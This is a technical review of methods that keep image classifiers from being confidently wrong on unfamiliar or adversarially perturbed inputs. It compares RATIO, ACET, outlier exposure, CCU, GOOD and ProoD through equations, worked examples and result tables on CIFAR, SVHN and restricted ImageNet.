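Augustin and colleagues developed RATIO ("Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution"), which perturbs both familiar images and outliers, whereas CCAT perturbs only familiar images and ACET only outliers. Their experiments compare RATIO with methods that lack one or more of its parts, and are the clearest side-by-side test of how each part affects confidence.

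### The objective

RATIO minimises the sum of two worst-case losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i} -\log p_y(z)\Bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o} -\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k \log p_k(z)\Bigr]$$

The first term is standard adversarial training within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon_i$ of each training image. The second term does the same within a distance $\epsilon_o$ of each outlier, but its target is the uniform distribution. The other methods are special cases. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives standard adversarial training, setting $\epsilon_i$ to zero gives ACET, and setting both $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_o$ to zero gives outlier exposure.

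The weight $\lambda$ is the ratio of foreign to familiar inputs that the classifier will receive in use. If one input in eleven is foreign, the expected loss is 10/11 of the first average plus 1/11 of the second. Dividing by 10/11 gives the second average a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$.

For CIFAR and SVHN, Augustin and colleagues set $\epsilon_o$ to 1 and $\epsilon_i$ to 0.25 or 0.5. A Euclidean change of 1, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 4.6 on the 0–255 scale. The two terms conflict only at points within both radii, which can exist only if a training picture and an outlier are at most 1.5 apart. Pictures with different content are usually much further apart. ALOE, a similar method from the same year, uses max-norm perturbations instead.

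The original ACET searched around outliers for the most confident point. RATIO and the version of ACET in this comparison instead search for the point with the highest cross-entropy against the uniform distribution. With ten classes, a prediction that gives 0.6 to one class and divides the rest evenly has a loss of 2.85. A prediction that gives about 0.11 to nine classes and $10^{-10}$ to the tenth has a loss of 4.28, so the search would choose it over the first, although it is hardly overconfident. Augustin and colleagues chose the cross-entropy loss because they found the original harder to optimise.

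### What each part does on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-50s, except for the ACET network, which was a smaller ResNet-18. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the OOD test images came from other datasets. Augustin and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every network before measuring confidence.

Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy when an attacker may change each test picture by up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. For the worst-case AUROC, the attacker changes each OOD picture by up to 1 to raise the network's confidence, but does not change the familiar pictures. The numbers after the names are the values of $\epsilon_i$, and all results are in per cent.

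| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC | Mean OOD confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 96.5 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 2.8 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 39.1 |
| Standard adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 2.2 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| Standard adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
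| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 2.7 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 33.9 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 2.8 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 31.9 |

Outlier exposure accounts for most of the fall in average confidence. On its own, it roughly halved average confidence, and adding the adversarial search did not lower it further. Even the best networks stayed at about 32%, well above the 10% target.

Training on adversarially perturbed outliers helps a detector withstand attacks. Under attack, AUROC fell from 96.5% to 8.7%, far below chance, with outlier exposure, which trains on unperturbed outliers. It stayed above 80% with ACET and RATIO, which perturb the outliers during training.

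Standard adversarial training, which uses no outliers, came out in between at 57.4%. A network that changes its output slowly around familiar images apparently does so around OOD images too, at least in part. But its confidence on the OOD images was already high before the attack, and its output changes faster around them than around familiar images. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were up to four times as successful when they started from OOD images rather than CIFAR-10 images.

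None of this improved calibration on familiar pictures, where the plain network had the lowest ECE.

The attacks on outliers give only upper bounds on the worst-case AUROC. Augustin and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and five restarts. To measure robust accuracy, they used AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that needs only the network's outputs. Since gradient attacks had missed many confident points on CCAT networks, a similar mix would have been a better test on the outliers too. The attack on outliers also used the same norm and radius as the training, so the results don't show how the networks respond to other kinds of perturbation.

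Augustin and colleagues also tested two networks that other groups had trained. The first used standard adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 and reached an AUROC of 81.8% on unperturbed pictures, compared with 88.9% for their own version. They attribute the difference to their more aggressive data augmentation, so a choice unrelated to the objective may account for the 7-point gap. The second was JEM-0, a classifier that also learns to generate images. Its developers had reported that it does not confidently classify nonsensical pictures, but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. They measured a mean OOD confidence of 69.7%, higher than the plain network's.

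### The other three datasets

The pattern mostly held on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad animal types. For restricted ImageNet, the outliers were the remaining ImageNet classes, with $\epsilon_o = 7$ and $\epsilon_i$ either 1.75 or 3.5. These radii are seven times those for CIFAR, but at the usual 224 × 224 pixels they allow the same average change per pixel value. The table gives worst-case AUROC and mean OOD confidence (MMC), in per cent, using the larger $\epsilon_i$ for standard adversarial training and the smaller for RATIO.

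| Training | SVHN, AUROC | SVHN, MMC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, MMC | Restricted ImageNet, AUROC | Restricted ImageNet, MMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.5 | 61.5 | 0.4 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Outlier exposure | 18.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 21.8 | 1.8 | 20.6 |
| ACET | 96.0 | 11.8 | – | – | 87.5 | 34.9 |
| Standard adversarial | 51.1 | 67.1 | 29.9 | 45.8 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| RATIO | 97.5 | 11.1 | 54.5 | 31.0 | 90.6 | 32.3 |

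SVHN was the easiest case, because web photographs look nothing like house numbers. RATIO's mean confidence on OOD inputs there was 11.1%, almost at the target. On restricted ImageNet, its worst-case AUROC was over 90%, and accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 95.5%.

RATIO did much worse on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC fell from 86.9% to 54.5% under attack, barely above chance, and its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for the plain network. Outlier exposure had a higher AUROC on unperturbed images (91.9%). It also gave lower average OOD confidence than RATIO on both CIFAR-100 and restricted ImageNet, so protecting against the worst case can make average performance worse.

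Calibration did not improve reliably either. RATIO had a lower ECE than the plain network in only one setting, restricted ImageNet with the larger radius (0.3% against 0.6%).

The ACET row has gaps because some networks failed to train. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues could not get good worst-case results with a ResNet-50, because the attack inside the training loop seemed to stop working. They used a ResNet-18 instead, but on CIFAR-100 that failed too. When the attack stops finding points where the network is confident, the measured outlier loss is low and training has nothing to correct, even though such points may still exist. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network showed signs of the same problem with noise as outliers. RATIO did not have this problem, and Augustin and colleagues suggest that the attacks on familiar images stabilised its training.

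### Robustness that comes from outliers

ACET classified 52.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, the most surprising result in the comparison because its training never perturbed a labelled photograph. ACET with noise had lowered confidence on attacked photographs, but this version also often labelled them correctly. Outlier exposure used the same source of outliers without perturbing them and scored 0.0%, so ACET's search for perturbations must explain the difference.

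The effect was smaller on SVHN and restricted ImageNet. ACET reached 28.8% on SVHN, compared with 68.1% for standard adversarial training at the larger radius. On restricted ImageNet, ACET reached only 6.2%, compared with 47.7% for standard adversarial training at the larger radius.

The outlier term also helps when the familiar images are already attacked during training. RATIO had higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training with the same $\epsilon_i$ on all four datasets and at both radii, with gains ranging from 0.3 points on SVHN to 6.3 points on restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, RATIO with a radius of 0.25 matched standard adversarial training with a radius of 0.5, and was 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered images.

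Augustin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an attack on an outlier exploits spurious features, patterns that sway the network without belonging to any class. Training the network to ignore them around outliers should also make it ignore them around photographs of cats and trucks. The second is that adversarial training overfits, and outliers serve as extra training data. Both loss terms reward an output that stays constant in a small ball around each picture, whatever that output is, so outliers give the network more training in keeping its output constant. The second explanation fits their observation that RATIO was most robust at the end of training, whereas standard adversarial training was not. They ran no experiment that separates the two explanations.

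They also suggest that the gain on SVHN was small because web photographs lack the specific structure of house numbers, so the outlier task is too easy to teach the network much. This doesn't explain ACET's 6.2% on restricted ImageNet, where the outliers were ordinary ImageNet photographs and should have been close to ideal.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) studied this question directly in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*. They call RATIO "practically identical" to their own method, but their focus was accuracy under attack, not OOD confidence. They worked out the first explanation for a two-class linear classifier whose inputs are features extracted by an earlier part of the network. One feature is robust and tracks the label on familiar images, but averages zero on outliers. The many other features are fragile and appear in both familiar images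 and outliers. On any given outlier, the fragile features all lean towards one class with strength $\eta$, and an attack of size $s$ pushes them further towards that class.

The training target at the attacked outlier is then a probability of 0.5. The expected gradient of the loss is approximately $\frac{1}{2}(\eta+s)$ for the weight on each fragile feature and $\frac{1}{2}s$ for the weight on the robust one, if that weight is positive. With $\eta = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, these are 0.75 and 0.25, so each step lowers each fragile weight three times as much as the robust weight. The robust weight still shrinks, so the method needs labelled pictures to raise it again. The argument assumes that familiar pictures and outliers share their fragile features, and the main question is whether this holds for real images.

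Lee and colleagues' experiments support that assumption to a degree. They filled half of every training batch with outliers and kept the batch size and number of steps the same, so the network saw half as many familiar pictures as in standard adversarial training. It still became more robust. But the size of the gain depended heavily on the attack. For a max-norm radius of 8 on CIFAR-10, they measured these accuracies (in per cent):

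| Attack | Standard adversarial training | With perturbed outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.9 | 56.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 100 steps | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| AutoAttack | 48.3 | 50.0 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The gain was under 2 points against that attack and AutoAttack, compared with almost 7 against PGD. Giving the outliers five times as much weight widened the difference: accuracy against 20-step PGD rose from 57.5% to 59.5%, while accuracy against the 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 52.7% to 51.2%. Lee and colleagues infer that outliers contain few of the fragile features that the stronger attack exploits. Alternatively, the uniform targets may flatten the network's predictions in a way that makes plain PGD less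 effective. Augustin and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, so this doubt applies less to their gains.

The extra-data explanation also has some support. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also made classifiers more robust by adding unlabelled pictures from other domains, and they identified theoretical settings where such pictures help more than unlabelled ones from the original domain. Both explanations are probably partly right.

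### What a confident outlier looks like

Augustin and colleagues also looked at the pictures their attacks produced. For a given starting picture and class, they searched within a set distance for the version that the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. A plain CIFAR-10 network initially gave one picture a confidence of 0.36 for "ship". A change of 0.5 in Euclidean distance raised this to 1.00, and the only visible change was high-frequency noise.

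With networks trained on perturbed pictures, parts of the chosen class began to appear, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and trucks, or antlers for deer. Standard adversarial training did about as well as RATIO at this on CIFAR-10. The two differed in when the confidence arrived. For one foreign picture per dataset, confidence rose with the allowed distance as follows:

| Network | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
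|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial, 0.5 ("truck") | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET ("truck") | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, RATIO, 0.25 ("cat") | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN, standard adversarial, 0.25 ("2") | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN, ACET ("2") | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
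| SVHN, RATIO, 0.25 ("2") | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The standard network was confident before any strong class features were visible, while RATIO mostly became confident only after they had appeared. These are single examples, and the researchers themselves judged what was visible. However, their curve of average confidence around Tiny Images pictures is consistent with them, showing that every method except RATIO and ACET was overconfident.

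If an outlier has been altered by a distance of 2.5 and now has a cat's ears and eyes, a confident "cat" may be a fair answer, and training the network to give every class 10% there would be a mistake. Augustin and colleagues saw class features at a distance of just 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and doubt that enforcing robustness beyond that makes sense. So the radius around outliers can't grow indefinitely, even with unlimited computing power.

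High confidence is a more serious failure within the training radius than beyond it. The CIFAR-100 version of RATIO was trained to keep confidence low on out-of-distribution images altered by a distance of up to 1. Yet a change of 0.5 to one such image raised the model's confidence that it showed a lizard from 0.43 to 0.95.

### Outliers that researchers can no longer use

All the CIFAR and SVHN results for outlier exposure, ACET and RATIO depend on 80 Million Tiny Images. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (*80 million tiny images*) collected 79,302,017 pictures from the internet, stored them at 32 × 32 pixels and loosely labelled each with one of 75,062 English nouns. Augustin and colleagues used the collection as a stand-in for all natural images.

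In mid-2020, within months of RATIO's first publication, the makers took 80 Million Tiny Images offline. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that the dataset contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures taken without consent, and that the makers asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to check by hand.

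Therefore, nobody can repeat these experiments exactly without going against that request, except for the restricted ImageNet experiments, because their outliers came from ImageNet.

A substitute for Tiny Images may not behave the same way. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, so the outliers matched the training pictures in source, size and processing, and a network had to tell them apart by content. With outliers from elsewhere, a network could instead learn to recognise differences in how the pictures were shrunk or compressed, and then fail on out-of-distribution pictures that lack those differences. However, Tiny Images also contains many pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and trucks, which should not get a uniform target. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by training a classifier with an eleventh class for outliers, then keeping the million pictures it placed in that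 class most confidently.

The choice of outliers affected robust accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy against 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 was 50.4% without outliers and 57.5% with Tiny Images. With house numbers, *Simpsons* characters or photographs of fashion products, it was between 53.3% and 53.9%, about half the gain from Tiny Images. The choice made less difference against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the gain was already small. They did not measure confidence on out-of-distribution images, which could depend more strongly on the outliers than robust accuracy does.

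## Proved upper limits on out-of-distribution confidence

ACET and RATIO search near each outlier for the point where the classifier is most confident, and train it to be less confident there. The search can miss points with higher confidence, so the highest confidence it finds is only a lower limit on the maximum in the neighbourhood. Proving that confidence is low throughout the neighbourhood requires an upper limit on that maximum.

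A tiny network shows how a search can fail. It has one input $z$, two hidden units and two classes, and its logits differ by

$$f_1 - f_2 = 3h_1 + h_2, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$$

Suppose $z$ may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.45, $h_1$ is zero and stays zero nearby, so the difference grows only if $z$ falls. A PGD search that starts there moves to 0.4 and stops, with a difference of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.646. But the maximum is at 0.6, where the difference is 1.0 and the confidence is 0.731. A search that starts above 0.5 would find it, but a picture with 3,072 values has far too many such regions to search each one.

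Training on outliers makes searches even less reliable, because it can make the network's output constant around them, so PGD has no gradient to follow. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein report that most out-of-distribution inputs to their MNIST networks lay in such regions. They therefore also started attacks from the points where other networks had been most confident. Without these extra starting points, CEDA looked much more robust than it was.

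### CCU: density models that take over far from the data

Meinke and Hein proposed certified certain uncertainty (CCU), which changes how the classifier computes its probabilities. CCU fits one density model to the familiar pictures, $p(x|i)$, and another to the outliers, $p(x|o)$. It then mixes the classifier's own softmax output $p(y|x,i)$ with the uniform distribution:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,i)\,p(x|i) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p(x|o)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)}$$

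Here $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of foreign to familiar inputs, set to 1. The output is almost the classifier's own where the familiar density is much higher, and it assigns every class a probability of about $1/K$ where the outlier density is much higher. Mixing in the uniform distribution never changes the predicted label.

Each density model is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in the outlier model at least twice as wide as the widest one in the in-distribution model. Wider Gaussians decay more slowly, so the outlier density dominates far from the data. Confidence therefore tends to $1/K$ in every direction, even though the ReLU classifier's own confidence tends to 1 in almost all directions.

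For example, suppose one input variable has a familiar bump and an outlier bump, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At a distance of 4 from zero, the outlier density is about 200 times the familiar density. With ten classes, confidence there is at most 0.104, whatever the classifier outputs.

The densities also limit confidence throughout a ball of radius $R$ around a point $x_0$:

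$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p(y|x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}$$

The value $b$ is the familiar density, computed as if the input had moved a distance $R$ straight towards every familiar bump, divided by the outlier density, computed as if the input had moved $R$ straight away from every outlier bump. In the example, a ball of radius 1 around a point at distance 5 has $b = 0.060$ and a limit of 0.151. This limit is higher than the 0.104 just calculated for the ball's nearest point because $b$ combines a move towards zero with a move away from it, and no input can make both.

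Meinke and Hein used this formula to find the largest region around each of 200 uniform noise images where CCU's confidence stays below $1.1/K$. These are the ellipsoids in which ACET trained on noise often failed. On all five datasets tested, attacks on outlier exposure found a point in every region at which the model's confidence exceeded its median confidence on in-distribution images. Attacks on ACET trained with web photographs succeeded in at most 3.5% of the regions. CCU cannot fail in these regions. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for plain training.

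Near realistic pictures, CCU's guarantees are too weak to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed them for max-norm perturbations, with a radius of 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Even around uniform noise, the proved limits were higher than the confidence on any in-distribution test picture. For noise, the limits are loose mostly because the guarantees apply to ellipsoids, while max-norm perturbations fill a cube. CCU measures distance relative to how much the training pictures vary, so a step in a direction of little variation can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equal step in the direction of most variation. By this measure, an ellipsoid must be enormous to contain even a small cube. Attacks on the noise failed, and AUROC stayed at 100%.

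CCU is vulnerable on photographs. The same attacks lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 93.0% to 23.3%. A hundred Gaussians are too coarse to separate photographs of chimpanzees from photographs of dogs, so near such images the output depends mainly on the unprotected classifier.

### GOOD: limits from interval arithmetic

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), proves its limits by interval bound propagation (IBP). Each pixel starts as an interval, its value plus or minus the radius, and each layer turns the intervals of the previous layer into new ones. If $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lower and upper ends of a layer's inputs, $W$ its weights and $c$ its offsets, the upper ends of its outputs are

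$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\max(W,0)\,\overline{x} + \min(W,0)\,\underline{x} + c\bigr)$$

Positive weights multiply the upper ends and negative weights the lower ends. For the lower ends of the outputs, the two swap places. In the tiny network:

1. The input $z$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. So $2z-1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and $h_1$ between 0 and 0.2.
3. Similarly, $1-z$ and $h_2$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
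4. The logit difference $3h_1+h_2$ therefore lies between 0.4 and 1.2.

The certified upper limit on confidence is 0.769, which corresponds to a difference of 1.2. The difference actually ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, so the true maximum confidence is 0.731. The bound is loose because it combines $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 0.6$, which cannot occur together because the first requires $z = 0.6$ and the second requires $z = 0.4$.

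With $K$ classes, GOOD computes an upper limit $D_{kl}$ on the difference between the logits of every pair of classes $k$ and $l$. Throughout the cube, confidence is then at most

$$\max_k \; \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-D_{kl}}}$$

Minimising this expression directly is numerically infeasible, because the $D_{kl}$ are very large early in training. For each outlier, GOOD instead adds the loss

$$\log\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\bigl(\max_{k,l} D_{kl}\bigr)^2\Bigr)$$

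A largest difference of 1,000 gives a loss of 13.1, and one of 1.2 gives a loss of 0.54. The logarithm keeps the outliers from dominating the ordinary classification loss on familiar pictures. The logarithmic loss is zero only if all logits are provably equal everywhere in the cube.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, adding the outlier loss at full strength from the start made the network give uniform predictions for every input, and it never recovered. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore raised the radius gradually over about 200 of the 900 training epochs.

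Some of the Tiny Images pictures used as outliers show CIFAR-10 classes, which caused another problem. A network can have provably low confidence around those pictures only if it also becomes less confident about real CIFAR-10 pictures. GOOD therefore sorts the 128 outliers in each batch by their proved limits and applies the worst-case loss, which lowers the limit, only to a set share of them with the lowest limits. The rest get the ordinary loss, which lowers confidence only at the picture itself. GOOD80 uses a share of 80%, so 102 outliers get the worst-case loss and 26 get the ordinary one.

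### What GOOD guarantees

Attacks give only an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit, calculated by comparing the network's confidence on unaltered in-distribution images with the proved upper limit on its confidence for each out-of-distribution image. It is zero for a network without a proved limit.

For the networks in the table, training enforced the limit on all outliers for MNIST and SVHN (GOOD100) and on 80% of them for CIFAR-10. The radii were 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. All results are percentages. The last two columns give the mean confidence on unaltered out-of-distribution images and the mean proved limit, as reported by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

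| Trained on | Foreign pictures | AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Mean confidence | Mean proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 | 10.8 | 40.8 |
| MNIST | Letters | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 | 27.1 | 99.2 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, greyscale | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
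| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 23.1 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 94.0 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 13.3 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 93.3 | 66.9 | 55.2 | 13.5 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 95.8 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 12.0 | 12.3 |

In the SVHN results, no perturbation within the radius can raise the network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures above 16.7%, even though it never trained on any pictures from that dataset.

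The guarantees for CIFAR-10 are much weaker. GOOD80's guaranteed AUROC is 42.3%, so perturbed CIFAR-100 images could still usually get higher confidence than CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues' attacks lowered the AUROC of outlier exposure to 11.0%, so GOOD80 is provably better than outlier exposure in the worst case. ACET's AUROC was 74.5% under attack, but its worst-case value could be much lower because it has no proved guarantee.

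The proved limit can be quite low for individual pictures. A model trained with outlier exposure gave one photograph of a chimpanzee 15% confidence for "dog", and a barely visible change raised this to 100%. For any change to the photograph within the same size limit, GOOD80's confidence in every class provably stays below 22.7%.

A guarantee is impossible for handwritten letters, because an "l" can look exactly like a 1 and a radius of 0.3 allows large changes to a letter. Even so, GOOD100 had a mean confidence of only 27.1% on unaltered letters, compared with 75.0% for ACET and 87.9% for outlier exposure. Training for the worst case can therefore greatly reduce overconfidence on unaltered inputs too.

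With the same architectures, GOOD and plain training reached accuracies of 98.7% and 99.4% on MNIST, 96.3% and 95.5% on SVHN, and 90.1% each on CIFAR-10. GOOD reduced calibration much more than accuracy. GOOD80's mean confidence on in-distribution CIFAR-10 images was 64.1%, 26 points below its accuracy, so its ECE was at least 0.26. Enforcing the limit on all outliers instead of 80% of them raised the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 54.2%, but cut the ordinary AUROC from 85.6% to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for plain training.

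### Why the proof costs so little accuracy

Researchers had already used interval bounds to certify labels, which means proving that no perturbation within the radius changes the predicted class of an in-distribution image. This lowered accuracy far more than GOOD did. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite earlier accuracies of 85.2% on SVHN at a radius of 0.01 and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. GOOD reached 96.3% on SVHN and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, with larger radii on both.

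As with ACET, this is probably because the network has to be insensitive to small changes only around outliers, where it has no classes to tell apart. To certify labels, it must provably give the same answer when any familiar picture changes slightly, even near the boundary between cats and dogs, where accuracy depends on fine detail.

A uniform prediction is also easy to certify. If the upper bound on a hidden unit's input is below zero, its output is exactly zero throughout the cube, and the output interval shrinks to a point. A network can switch off most of its units around outliers and get a nearly exact bound, but it needs active units to classify in-distribution inputs. Interval arithmetic therefore gives tight bounds in the flat regions where PGD fails.

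This works only when outliers and familiar pictures are easy to separate. When they overlap, as CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images do, the network becomes less confident on familiar pictures. GOOD also requires a network that interval arithmetic can handle, and its eight-layer CIFAR-10 network was about five points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet. When Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein applied GOOD's code and settings to CIFAR-100 in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021), accuracy stayed below 25%.

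### ProoD: a separate certified discriminator

Meinke and colleagues' own method, ProoD, leaves the proof to a small second network. This discriminator estimates the probability $p(i|x)$ that an input is familiar, while an ordinary classifier of any architecture supplies the class probabilities. The combined prediction is

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1-p(i|x)\bigr)$$

It has the same form as CCU's, but $p(i|x)$ now comes from a network with a certified bound instead of from Gaussian bumps. The classifier's own probability can never exceed 1, so a bound on the discriminator also limits the combined confidence:

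$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} p(y|x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} p(i|x')$$

With ten classes and a discriminator that provably stays below 0.2, confidence is at most 0.28.

The discriminator outputs a single logit $g(x)$, which gives $p(i|x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Its training loss is $\log(1+e^{-g(x)})$ on each familiar picture and $\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})$ on each outlier $z$, where $\overline{g}(z)$ is the interval bound on $g$ within a radius of 0.01. This single bound replaces GOOD's bounds on every pair of classes, and training was much more stable. Meinke and colleagues then froze the discriminator and trained the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined prediction.

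This training treats foreign and familiar inputs as equally common, which makes $p(i|x)$ low even for many familiar inputs. To correct for this, ProoD adds a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ before the classifier is trained. For CIFAR-10, $\Delta$ is 3, which amounts to assuming about 20 familiar inputs for every foreign one. But the shift weakens the limits a great deal. If the discriminator's output is provably below 0.1 before the shift, the shift raises the limit on confidence from 0.19 to 0.72.

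Meinke and colleagues used Open Images, a large public photo collection, as outliers for the CIFAR networks, and other ImageNet classes for restricted ImageNet. All results are AUROC in per cent, and the attacks and guarantees use a radius of 0.01:

| Trained on | Foreign pictures | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
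| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 0.9 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 97.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.4 | 0.2 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 92.3 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.7 | 0.4 | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.4 |

ProoD's accuracy was within 0.2 points of outlier exposure's on all three datasets. Its AUROC under attack and its guaranteed AUROC were nearly equal, so better attacks or tighter proofs could change them very little. Uniform noise was an exception, where the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC was 94.7% under attack but the guaranteed AUROC was only 35.0%.

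Each network makes up for the other's weakness. The discriminator alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 62.9% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, but it has a guaranteed AUROC of 57.1%. The classifier detects unaltered out-of-distribution images well but has no protection against attacks. The discriminator can also be added to an existing classifier without retraining it. This gave a guaranteed AUROC of 44.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the 46.1% in the table.

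Meinke and colleagues also added the discriminator to a CIFAR-10 classifier that had undergone adversarial training on in-distribution images. Without the discriminator, attacks within the radius of 0.01 lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 82.7% to 75.3%, so training against larger perturbations of in-distribution images had substantially protected the classifier around out-of-distribution ones too. With the discriminator, AUROC under attack was 75.6%, but the guaranteed value was only 14.3%, because the bound assumes that the classifier may be fully confident anywhere and so does not take its robustness into account.

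### Removing the rise in confidence at infinity

ProoD also prevents confidence from tending to 1 far from the data. This requires all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative, so ProoD defines each one as $-e^{h}$ and trains $h$.

Far enough along a ray, the output of each unit in the last hidden layer is a linear function of distance. Its slope can't be negative, because the output would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for a ReLU. So each output either stays constant or grows. If any grows, the negative weights make the logit $g$ fall, so the discriminator's probability tends to zero and the combined confidence tends to $1/K$.

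Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, with values $0.5\alpha$ and 1 at a distance $\alpha$ along the ray, and that their weights are −1 and −2 and the offset is 3. Then $g = 1 - 0.5\alpha$. The discriminator's output is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.0001 at $\alpha = 20$. With ten classes, confidence at $\alpha = 20$ is therefore at most 0.1001.

The proof requires at least one unit to grow, because the discriminator's output stays constant in any direction where all the units do. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by gradient ascent, but the discriminator's probability fell to zero in all 100 directions the search produced. They noticed no loss of accuracy or detection performance from the negative weights.

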